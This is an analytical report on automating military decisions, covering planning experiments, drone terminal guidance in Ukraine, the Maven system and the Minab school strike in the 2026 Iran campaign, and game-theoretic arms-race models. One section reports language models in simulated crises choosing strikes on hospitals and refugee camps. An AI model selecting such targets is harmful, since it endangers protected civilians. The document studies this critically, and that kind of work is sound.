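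All these trials tested prediction and action. A person had already decided that the other aircraft was the opponent, so the software never had to decide whether to fight. The Air Force has kept that division of labour in its drone programme. When a YFQ-44A drone fired a missile at a simulated target, the service kept human oversight of the weapon's release, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*.

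### Plans written by machines

For operational decisions, the best public evidence comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH, which compared planning software with military staff. In the second experiment, held in the summer of 2025, seven teams had two weeks to build tools that would choose the best available weapon for each target. A general reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather.

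The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more favorable account, saying the software was about as accurate as the staff. Both accounts could be true if the staff also made mistakes. In one case, according to the department, a single correction would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two of the companies each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of those were valid, an officer would have had to identify about 90 invalid solutions for each problem.

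The third experiment, in September 2025, set harder problems that combined air, sea, space, cyber and electronic warfare. One was to protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that American, British and Canadian staff took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97%.

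Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports several caveats from the Air Force colonel in charge. The organisers had deliberately put the staff under pressure and given them work outside their normal training. One participant was a junior airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. Everyone received about 20 pages of background documents, which the best software retained but people forgot. The company that scored 97% had converted all the spreadsheets and written guidance into a form its tool could use. Writing such plans is only one of 13 steps towards an order that forces can carry out, and none of the tools was ready for operational use.

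The 97% and 48% figures therefore compare the best of several tools with people working on unfamiliar problems. Even so, the software coped better with novelty than the staff did once the organisers had described the situation accurately, which is evidence that machines do not always fail in new situations. The result also supports Goldfarb and Lindsay's emphasis on data, because the winning company had put so much human work into preparing the data. In a real campaign, the descriptions would be incomplete and partly false. A viable plan can also lose to an enemy who responds cleverly, and the score did not measure that risk.

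The Air Force has since begun to address this. The same colonel says in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the experiments are moving towards game theory and ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Military Strategy Magazine draws on experiments at the US Army War College to question whether language models are suited to operational and strategic planning at all in the near term.

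### Language models and the law of targeting

A viable plan can still be illegal. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) measured how often language models chose targets that the laws of war protect. He ran 90 simulated air crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each run, six copies of one model played six invented countries for 14 turns, and each country chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. The list included five purely civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and five dual-use targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as bridges and power plants.

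| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | about 67% | about 33% | about 17% |
| Civilian-target strikes per run (95% confidence interval) | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

LLaMA was more likely than either of the other models to strike a civilian target at least once in a run, and both differences were statistically reliable. Only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically reliable for the number of civilian strikes, and the differences between models in dual-use strikes could be due to chance. Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target a rough casualty figure based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average figure for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7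 in late ones. Gemini chose 1.82 times as many dual-use strikes when the crisis was set in the Middle East as when an otherwise identical crisis was set in the South China Sea.

In each run, six countries could take up to three actions per turn for 14 turns, or 252 actions in total. LLaMA's strikes on civilian targets were only about 1.4% of that maximum. That error rate would be excellent for sorting spare parts but is unacceptable when an error means bombing a hospital.

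Drinkall compared the three models with one another, not with human officers, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The figures are therefore poor evidence of what a military system would do in late 2026. The distinction between the two kinds of target should stay relevant for longer. Engineers can stop software from proposing a strike on a refugee camp by deleting the option, but they cannot do the same for bridges and power plants, because whether such a strike is lawful depends on what the enemy is using the target for and how many civilians would suffer.

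### Why war is hard to test for

Success in a few trials is weak evidence of a low failure rate. If a machine fails with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate consistent with a perfect record at the 95% confidence level. After five wins out of five, as in AlphaDogfight, that rate is 45%. After 27 intercepts in 27 attempts, it is about 10%. Showing that a machine fails less than once in 1,000 times takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

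Engineers can run that many trials for a gun that shoots at target drones, but the calculation also holds only if the trials resemble the war, and an enemy will try to make them differ. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever adversary facing a machine that is good at one problem to change the problem. He might paint decoys to match the images the software learned from, or move his headquarters into an apartment block. Such deception makes a machine's peacetime error rate a poor guide to its error rate in battle, though it does not automatically favour human decision-makers, because people fall for tricks too.

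Some decisions are also too rare to produce useful statistics. Governments have faced only a handful of warnings of nuclear attack, such as the false alarm that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov assessed in 1983. A simulator can generate millions more, but they will reflect its designers' beliefs about how such crises unfold.

Even frequent decisions may leave no reliable record of whether they were right. After an air strike on a car, the attacker may never learn who was inside. If a campaign succeeds, nobody can observe whether fewer people would have died under a different plan. A machine that learns from such records may learn to repeat the army's mistakes, and it will then score well on a test that uses the same records.

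### Where the premise holds now

The feasibility premise is true for some engagement decisions, partly true for operational ones and unproven for strategic ones.

| Decision | Can armed forces rely on a machine in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Shooting down missiles in an area clear of civilian aircraft | Yes |
| Manoeuvring a fighter against an opponent that people have chosen | In controlled trials. Not shown against an enemy who jams and deceives |
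| Attacking objects with a distinctive military signature, such as an air-defence radar | Often, if people have checked the area and kept the mission short |
| Attacking people, or vehicles that civilians also use | No, unless a person has already identified the target |
| Matching weapons to targets and drafting plans | As proposals for staff to check |
| Setting the priorities of a campaign | No |
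| Starting, escalating or ending a war | No |

The two rows on attacking objects and people differ mainly because of what a sensor can detect. A sensor can identify an air-defence radar by its emissions, and civilians rarely operate anything similar. But a fighter and a farmer may carry the same rifle and drive the same pickup truck, and whether either is a lawful target can depend on what he is doing or whether he is trying to surrender. Better image recognition will identify the rifle and the truck more often, but it will not settle those questions unless the sensor also captures enough of the man's behaviour.

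The reliability of a machine's plans depends on the people who check them, and on whether they keep checking once the software is usually right. There is no test that could establish an error rate for setting campaign priorities or deciding to go to war, and no agreed standard for what counts as an error. A more capable model could still give a government better advice on these decisions than its own staff does, but the government couldn't tell, because it would have no record of comparable decisions.

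## The military advantages of removing the human

According to the advantage premise, an army fights better when machines make its decisions. A person in the loop needs time to approve each action, attention to supervise each weapon, a radio link to send orders and staff hours to prepare options. Automation can save all of these, but much of the evidence concerns machines that speed up the work around a human decision, which is weaker support for automating the decision itself.

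### Seconds to respond

The curve of the earth hides a missile flying just above the waves from a ship's radar for most of its journey. A radar 16 metres above the water first detects a missile flying at 4 metres when it is about 25 kilometres away. At 280 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship 89 seconds later. An operator who needs 15 seconds to examine each track and approve a shot can handle five missiles in that time, but eight arriving together would take 120 seconds. The operator actually has less than 89 seconds, because the ship's interceptors need time to reach the missiles.

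With two operators, a navy could approve shots at eight missiles in 60 seconds. An officer could also approve shots at the whole group at once. But adding operators doesn't help when the warning time is shorter than the time one approval takes, as in the last row of this table.

| Missile speed | First seen at | Warning | Approvals by one operator | Approvals by four operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
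| 280 m/s | 25 km | 89 s | 5 | 20 |
| 840 m/s | 25 km | 30 s | 1 | 4 |
| 280 m/s | 4 km | 14 s | 0 | 0 |

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that countries have had automatic defences since at least the 1980s because of this lack of time. Bases face the same problem when an enemy fires rockets from a few kilometres away.

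The cost rule strongly favours the machine here. A person who runs out of time after the fifth missile lets the sixth, seventh and eighth through, an error rate of 100%. A machine with a 50% error rate on those missiles would still be an improvement, as long as it did not shoot down too many innocent aircraft.

Although the argument is old, it has not been tested much in combat. Scharre said that armed forces have not widely used these systems in their automatic modes, and accidents have happened, including Patriot batteries that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003. The advantage also disappears when the attack is small. If one missile arrives every hour, a crew loses nothing by approving each shot, and it may notice an airliner that the software would misidentify. This is a good reason to build the automatic mode but leave it off most of the time.

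### One person, many drones

A pilot who steers a drone by hand can fly only one at a time. If software does part of the work, the maximum number of drones one pilot can fly is the length of the flight divided by the time each drone needs the pilot's attention.

Suppose a drone flies two kilometres at 25 metres a second, which takes 80 seconds. If software takes over for the last 500 metres, the pilot is needed for only 60 of those seconds and can fly at most 1.3 drones at a time on average. If software also handles navigation, and he spends only 10 seconds choosing a target, he can direct up to eight, though in practice he would manage fewer because several drones may need him at the same moment. His attention stops limiting the number of drones only when software chooses the targets as well.

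Ukraine has an interest in raising this number, since Russia has more than three times its population. But having one person run several systems at once is still mostly a hope. Scharre said in the same interview that the tens of thousands of drones at the front were mostly under remote control and did not cooperate in any way.

An army can remove soldiers from danger without removing them from decisions. *War by Other Means* (Severini 2026) describes an assault near the town of Lyptsi in December 2024, in which Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade overran Russian positions with ground robots and aerial drones. Soldiers piloted the machines remotely, with no Ukrainian soldier on the battlefield. The brigade risked fewer lives without letting software choose targets. Such an assault can need as many operators as an ordinary one needs infantry.

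Coordination between drones would be a further advantage. If 20 drones attack 20 vehicles and each picks a vehicle at random, without knowing what the others have picked, they will attack about 13 vehicles on average. The other seven will be left alone because some drones will pick the same vehicle. If the drones share their choices, they can attack all 20. They can also time their arrival so that the defender faces every drone at once, which makes the approval problem on the ship much worse.

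Scharre expects coordination to matter more than the drones themselves. Armies divide soldiers into squads, platoons and companies largely because no commander can give orders to 10,000 people individually. A network of drones would not need that hierarchy. It could attack from several directions, or repair gaps in its communications as it lost drones. He thinks the shift to such swarms will probably take decades.

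Even a swarm does not have to choose its own targets, because an officer could approve a list of 20 vehicles and let the software decide which drone attacks each one. The case for removing the officer's approval becomes strong only if targets appear and vanish faster than he can update the list. Coordination also depends on links between the drones, so an enemy who can jam those links can force the drones to operate separately.

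### Jamming and the last 500 metres

The small attack drones common in Ukraine usually need two radio links, one for the pilot's commands and one for the drone's video. Jamming either can make the pilot miss. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes electronic warfare as one of the main reasons for developing onboard autonomy.

A link can also fail without jamming. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, explained that steep dives sometimes make an antenna lose its satellite. His account, originally given to Business Insider, appears in Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*. He said many Ukrainian drones now have a target lock, which works as follows:

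1. The operator finds a target on the video feed and marks it.
2. Software stores what the target looks like and follows it from one camera image to the next.
3. The software corrects the drone's course as the target moves.
4. If the link fails, the drone continues towards the target the operator marked.

This is terminal guidance, and under the definitions set out earlier, it does not make the drone an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. One widely used version comes from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose device takes control for up to the last 500 metres. Dozens of Ukrainian military units use its drone, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), and Russia is also deploying AI-enabled drones.

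The latest figures on use come from Ukraine's defence ministry and its technology accelerator, Brave1, which report a tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes during 2026 (Defense Daily, *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*). The growth rate means little without the starting number, and both organisations promote the technology. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov's claim that drones carry out 95% of battlefield strikes, quoted in Thomas (2026), *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, covers drones of every kind, not only AI-guided ones.

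Hit rates are harder to establish. The ministry and Brave1 ran large trials in which each drone had to fly two kilometres and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away. The trials were a reasonable test of terminal guidance, though a vehicle in a trial may be easier to see than one whose crew is hiding it. In 2025, Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) estimated that autonomous guidance raises the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. Taking the middle of each range, a force would need about 6.7 drones per hit without guidance and 1.3 with it, so guidance would be worth buying even if it made each drone almost five times as expensive. The estimate did not come from a controlled trial, and reliable public figures for the cost per hit are scarce. The Fourth Law's founder made a much larger claim to NPR, that AI "can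 make you 10,000 times more effective", but this is best treated as advertising.

Finding a target is much harder for a drone than following one. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets, because the rest are under camouflage. If that is typical, it is best for now to have a person find the target and software follow it. A drone that searched alone would survive jamming just as well but would miss many targets a person would find.

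Some drones already do more than follow a marked target. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones in lorries close to Russian air bases and said it hit 41 aircraft. According to Ukraine, drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route, and their warheads went off automatically when they detected their targets. People had chosen the bases and the route, and an air base contains few civilian objects that could be mistaken for a bomber.

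Reports conflict over whether either side uses fully autonomous weapons. Severini writes that both have fielded fully autonomous drones that have killed soldiers, but names no incident. According to Dnes.bg, Business Insider reported that Ukraine does not fight with fully automated weapons and that people largely keep control over the choice of targets. Both could be right if such drones exist but are rare. An expert who spoke to UNN expected operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term, because a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could make an error and endanger civilians or its own side.

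### Cable instead of autonomy

Both armies also use fibre-optic drones, which defeat jamming while keeping a human pilot in control. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries commands and video as light. There is no radio link to jam, and the pilot can watch the target and call off the attack until the last moment. Severini notes that the cable limits the drone's range and mobility. The drone can fly no farther than its cable, which adds weight and can snag on trees or wreckage.

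| Type of drone | Who picks the target | Can a person stop the attack under heavy jamming? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled | Pilot | No, and the drone probably misses | Jamming |
| Radio with terminal guidance | Pilot | No, once the link has failed | The software may lose the target |
| Fibre-optic | Pilot | Yes | Short range, and one pilot for each drone |
| Independent target selection | Software | No, unless a link survives | Camouflage and mistaken identity |

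Armies also counter jamming by having pilots steer drones through miles of fiber-optic cable, so jamming does not make automation unavoidable. They will accept either solution if the drone hits its target. Autonomy has the advantage at long range, where cable is impractical, and in letting one person direct more drones. At short range, a pilot using cable is still competitive.

### Maven in the war with Iran

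On 28 February 2026, the United States began Operation Epic Fury, a large air campaign against Iran. The campaign relied on the Maven Smart System, planning software that the data company Palantir built from Project Maven. The software recognises objects in images, draws on radar data and intercepted signals, suggests targets and recommends weapons for them. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used the software to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons.

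Maven also contained Anthropic's language model Claude, whose role is less clear. The Washington Post, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The reports may be describing different stages of the process, since a point of interest becomes a target only after staff have identified and vetted it.

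Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said advanced AI tools can turn work that took hours or days into seconds, though DefenseScoop notes that he did not identify the systems. The best official evidence on scale comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said American forces used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. His figure gives a rough picture of the pace when combined with two earlier counts. U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives approximately 6,000 targets for the first 13 days, and press reports give more than 1,000 for the first 24 hours.

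| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First day | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 13 | About 5,000 | About 420 |
| Days 14 to 38 | About 7,000 | About 280 |

CSIS likewise found that the campaign settled at between 300 and 500 targets a day after three weeks, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

The pace fell while the use of Maven grew. A Pentagon spokesperson said that classified use rose 89% from one month to the next during the campaign and at one point reached about 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are the small pieces of text a language model processes). Planners had prepared the first day's target list beforehand, so that day is not a fair baseline. Even so, the later decline suggests that something other than software speed limited the campaign, such as the supply of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets.

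These figures show heavy use, but not how much difference the software made. Nobody can compare the war with the same war fought without Maven, and the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what its AI tools had produced. The Air Force planning experiments described earlier are better evidence of speed, because staff and software worked on the same problems. In both the war and the experiments, people still approved the results, so the advantage came from preparing them faster.

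Faster analysis can also produce mistakes faster. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and that Air Force Times repeats, put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, it fell below 30%. If the software examines 1,000 objects in the time an analyst examines 100, then at the 60% and 84% rates the software gets 600 right and 400 wrong, while the analyst gets 84 right and 16 wrong. Someone must sort out the software's 400 errors before anyone fires. The figures predate the war in Iran by at least two years, and the version used there may have been much better.

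### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

The basic error, which is well documented, was that American databases still listed the school as a military site. The school's land had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, but a wall separated the two by 2016, and the school later had its own website. An analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database. This account comes from Bloomberg's reconstruction of the Pentagon's inquiry,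 which The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises.

People had several chances to catch the error. Intelligence staff, image specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, and confidence that it was military remained high. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team examined the site. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, reports that senior commanders also bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

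AI's contribution is less certain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials also told Bloomberg that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials told Semafor that the people who gave the system outdated data were to blame.

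These accounts are compatible. Software can recommend a target because a person listed it as military in an old database entry, and staff can then trust the recommendation too much. Public evidence does not show that any software decided on the strike by itself. It also does not show whether Maven first proposed the site or only passed on an existing entry, or whether staff working without Maven would have caught the mistake. The Pentagon's report might answer these questions, but in October 2026 officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest.

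The strike is better evidence about haste than about autonomy. Planners had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets within days. A reviewer working around the clock for three days could spend just over four minutes on each. Commanders can use the time that software saves to strike more targets or to check each one more carefully, and here they chose to strike more. After the strike, Palantir reportedly built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to reject it.

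### When speed does not help

In targeting doctrine revised without announcement in April 2026, the Pentagon predicts that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", Bloomberg reported. The Pentagon also warns in the doctrine against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and a Pentagon official said that a person always remains in the loop for critical operational decisions.

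How much speed helps depends on how much of the total time the automated step takes. If that step takes a fraction *f* of the time and software makes it *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Speeding up one step of an operation can save no more time than that step took, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a strike on an underground factory takes 72 hours, of which target analysis takes six. The rest goes on political approval, moving bombs and tanker aircraft into place, and waiting for clear weather. Making the analysis 100 times faster shortens the operation by about six hours, making it only 9% faster. But if a ship needs 20 seconds to respond to a missile and the operator's approval takes 15 of them, removing the approval makes the response four times as fast. For this reason, evidence from missile defence is a poor guide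 to campaigns on land. In Rodriguez's interview, Scharre expected AI to spread fastest in cyberwarfare, where logistics does not slow the fighting.

A quick decision is also worth less when the target cannot move. Suppose an hour of checking reduces the chance of a wrongful strike from 2% to 0.5%, and each wrongful strike counts as a loss of 1,000. The check then prevents an expected loss of 15. If the target is a missile launcher worth 100, with a 30% chance of driving away during that hour, waiting loses an expected 30, so it is better to strike at once. For a building, waiting loses almost nothing. The school in Minab had been there for years and would still have been there the next day. The surprise of a massive first blow may be a reason to strike many sites at once, but planners could still have dropped the doubtful ones.

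Striking more targets may not help win the war either. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) distinguishes efficiency, which saves time and labour, from achieving the purpose of a war. During the Vietnam War, the United States used computers to process data from sensors in the jungles of Laos and attack North Vietnamese supply lines. The system was expensive, easy to fool, and mildly successful at best. Decades later, industrial-scale targeting in Afghanistan did not stop the insurgents from retaking the country. These cases refute the idea that fast targeting wins wars by itself, but not the advantage premise, since a force can fight better and still lose.

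Ferguson's *Ghost in the Machine* uses history to argue against the belief that unmanned weapons can replace soldiers. He expects a war for survival between equally advanced states to escalate until only large numbers of people can settle it, and he thinks machines will make wars easier to start and harder to finish. Most unmanned weapons still have human operators, but if he is right, a state that automated its weapons and shrank its army to pay for them could end up weaker.

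### Ranking the advantages

The order below reflects the evidence that each advantage is real and that obtaining it requires removing a human decision.

1. **Reaction time in close defence.** When the warning is shorter than an approval, no arrangement of crews can replace an automatic mode. Limited combat use leaves its reliability less certain than the need for it.
2. **Resistance to jamming.** Daily use in a major war is strong evidence for terminal guidance, even though interested parties supply most of the figures. But a person still picks the target. The evidence for independent selection is much weaker, and at short range fibre-optic cable offers an alternative.
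3. **Planning tempo.** Experiments show that software drafts plans far faster than staff do, and the Iran campaign shows that a military will use such software on a huge scale. Neither shows an advantage from removing the officer who approves the plan.
4. **Numbers.** The arithmetic is sound, and large coordinated swarms could eventually make this the most important advantage. So far the evidence is mostly projection, because the drones that fight in large numbers mostly have their own pilots and do not coordinate.

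## How rivalry between states pushes them to automate

In May 2016, the US deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, asked an audience at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, what America would do if its competitors "go to Terminators" while its own machines still only helped people, and the Terminators turned out to make decisions faster, "even if they're bad". *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) calls this a classic security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, and they respond by doing the same.

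Work's question is the hardest case for the premise of competitive pressure, because it assumes that the machines make worse decisions. Whether bad, fast decisions can beat good, slow ones depends on how many attempts each side gets. Suppose two guns face each other. A machine aims one, takes two seconds per shot and hits half the time. A crew aims the other, takes ten seconds per shot and hits 90% of the time. The machine gets four shots before the crew can fire, which gives it a 94% chance of at least one hit. But if each gun has only one shell, the machine wins 50% of the duels and the crew 45%, and if the machine's accuracy drops to 40%, the crew wins more often. Speed makes up for bad judgment when a force can try again, as a gun shooting at missiles often can. It does not help a government that has started a war by mistake, because the government cannot make that decision again.

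Some Chinese military scholars have imagined a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for people to make the decisions. In 2017, the retired US Marine general John Allen and the technology executive Amir Husain called a similar future "hyperwar". In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre compared the commander in such a war to a coach on the sidelines, who can change the general instructions but cannot step in during play. He expects this shift to take decades.

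Work did not want that future. At the same event he argued for machines that help people make better decisions and for teams of manned and unmanned vehicles, according to DSIAC's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016). A year later he said America would not "design weapons that decide what target to hit", as Breaking Defense (2017) reported. His question remains open, though, because a state can prefer restraint and still abandon it once a rival does.

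### A game with two states

Game theory shows when rivalry pushes states to automate. Suppose two states each choose whether to automate or abstain, without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 3 if both abstain and 2 if both automate. If only one automates, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters in this first game.

Whatever its rival does, a state does better by automating. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival shows restraint, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival automates. Both therefore automate and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the game people usually have in mind when they call automation unstoppable.

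Changing a single payoff changes the result:

| Game | Both restrain | Both automate | Automate alone | Abstain alone | A state automates... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | whatever the rival does |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | only if it doubts that the rival will restrain |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | only if it expects the rival to restrain |

In the stag hunt, automating alone brings only 2.5, perhaps because the machines are unreliable. Each state now does best by matching its rival's choice, so its decision depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to restrain. Let *p* be that probability. Restraint is then worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and automation 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is worth more when *p* is above two-thirds. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint will still automate if each thinks there is a 60% chance that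 the other will restrain.

In a game of chicken, joint automation is a disaster worth 0 to each state, such as an accidental war set off by their automated forces. A state that expects its rival to automate would now rather abstain and get 1. But each state would most like to automate while the other abstains, so each has a reason to commit to automating early and publicly. If neither can tell what the other will do, in equilibrium each automates half the time, and both automate in a quarter of cases.

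States also face their rivals repeatedly. Suppose the two states in the prisoner's dilemma choose again every year, and each holds back from automating until it catches the other doing it, after which both automate for good. A state that cheats gets 4 a year until it is caught and 2 a year afterwards, while an honest state gets 3 a year. If a state values each year at 90% of the year before, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for at least seven years. If a state values each year at only 70% of the year before, perhaps because it expects a war soon, two hidden years are enough. Slow inspections might therefore deter cheating between calm rivals but not between rivals that fear war.

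### Which game are states playing?

Whether rivalry pushes states to automate depends on the kind of decision. Automatic anti-missile guns may pose no dilemma. A gun that protects a ship hardly threatens anyone who isn't shooting at the ship, so rival navies may both be safer if both have such guns than if neither does. If so, states automate these guns because missiles are fast, whether or not their rivals do the same, and the guns' widespread use is only weak evidence that competition drives automation.

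As the previous section showed, a state that automates its attack weapons while its rival does not seems to gain much where jamming cuts the link to a distant pilot, but little where the slow part of an operation is moving bombs and aircraft into place. In the second case, a government that automates accepts a machine's errors for little military benefit, so its situation is less like a prisoner's dilemma and more like a stag hunt.

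How fast a latecomer can catch up matters as much. If a state can copy its rival's system within months, it loses little by abstaining, and the rival gains little by automating first. If automating alone is then worth 2.8 and abstaining alone 2.2, each state does best to wait, whatever the other does. If catching up takes ten years and a war may come in five, the original payoffs are more realistic.

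How much harm rival states would suffer if they all automated is the hardest of these facts to establish. Scharre gives poison gas in the First World War as an example of mutual loss. Germany pursued it partly out of fear of French work on gas, and it increased the suffering on both sides without giving either a significant advantage. Joint automation might be no worse than that, or it might lead to wars that nobody can stop. Governments that expect such wars have a reason for restraint that others lack, even if they face the same rivals.

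Unlike the state in the model, a real state chooses among many degrees of automation, has several rivals, and contains ministries and companies with their own interests. But the model does show that rivalry alone does not make automation inevitable. The premise also depends on the payoffs being like those in the first row of the table, or on governments believing they are.

### Competition as selection

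Dafoe argues that competition drives technological change, and his argument does not depend on governments calculating correctly. He proposes that military and economic competition selects among technologies and the ways societies organise around them, leaving only a few paths open over time, whatever people would have liked.

His condition is that the claim applies only at a large scale. The history of any one weapon is full of personalities, budgets and accidents, and a historian can rightly say that people chose it. Across many states and a long period, those differences may cancel out, while the effect of competition adds up. So the claim could be right about the next hundred years without predicting what the French or Indian army will have automated by 2030.

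The best modern test comes from Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that new technology is always opposed by some domestic groups, such as firms that will lose business, and that a government gives in to them when it feels safe. Governments feel less safe when power is spread evenly among states, because more countries are strong enough to risk a confrontation. Milner and Solstad therefore expect technology to spread faster in such periods.

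They followed 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, from 1820 to 2008, with more than 80,000 yearly observations. They measured the concentration of power using each state's share of the world's people, soldiers, military spending, energy use and steel. When concentration fell one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) below its average, the rate of adoption rose from about 4.3% to 5.6% a year, a 31% increase. Changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. The effect was about 20% larger when they excluded televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat.

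Sweden's railways are an example of how rivalry can push a state to adopt a technology. For more than 25 years, the Swedish parliament had debated and rejected state funding for railways. Then the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and Sweden soon decided to build. Fear prompted the change, since Swedes had long known that trains could move troops. The man who later ran the financing compared railways to fortifications.

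This is good evidence that rivalry can overcome domestic resistance, but none of the 20 technologies is a weapon. Milner and Solstad think their theory may fit missile guidance and similar technology less well, because states try to keep it from one another. They also count the Cold War, with its two dominant powers, as a time of concentrated power. If the United States and China come to dominate in the same way, their theory implies that other states will face less pressure to adopt new technology.

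In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) studied military technology over almost 10,000 years. They recorded which of 46 military technologies each of 373 societies in 35 regions of the world had, and tested what predicted a region's level of military technology a century later. World population, closeness to the Silk Road trade routes, and the spread of iron and cavalry all predicted it. The main factors explained about 72% of the variation, even without using a region's past level or its cultural relations. A society's own size and the sophistication of its government made no detectable difference.

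That last result fits Dafoe's argument, since it suggests that a society's weapons depended more on its contact with other societies than on its own characteristics. Turchin and colleagues suggest that mounted archers from the steppe forced neighbouring farming societies to adopt cavalry or invent defences against it. But they did not measure competition itself, and both ideas and armies travel along trade routes. They also cannot always tell whether a people copied a weapon or was conquered by invaders who had it, although either would count as selection.

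Both studies concern tools that made commanders stronger and left them in control; a king who bought cavalry, for example, still decided when it charged. Automating the decision to attack means giving up some of that control, so rulers have reasons to resist it that they did not have with iron swords. The historical record supports the view that competition spreads useful technology, but it is much weaker evidence about whether competition will lead states to automate the decision to attack.

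### The cost of changing an army

Even a state that wants to copy its rival may be unable to. Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that adopting a military innovation takes money and organisational change, and that the organisational change is harder the more the innovation alters what a force sees as its main task and which of its members have the highest standing.

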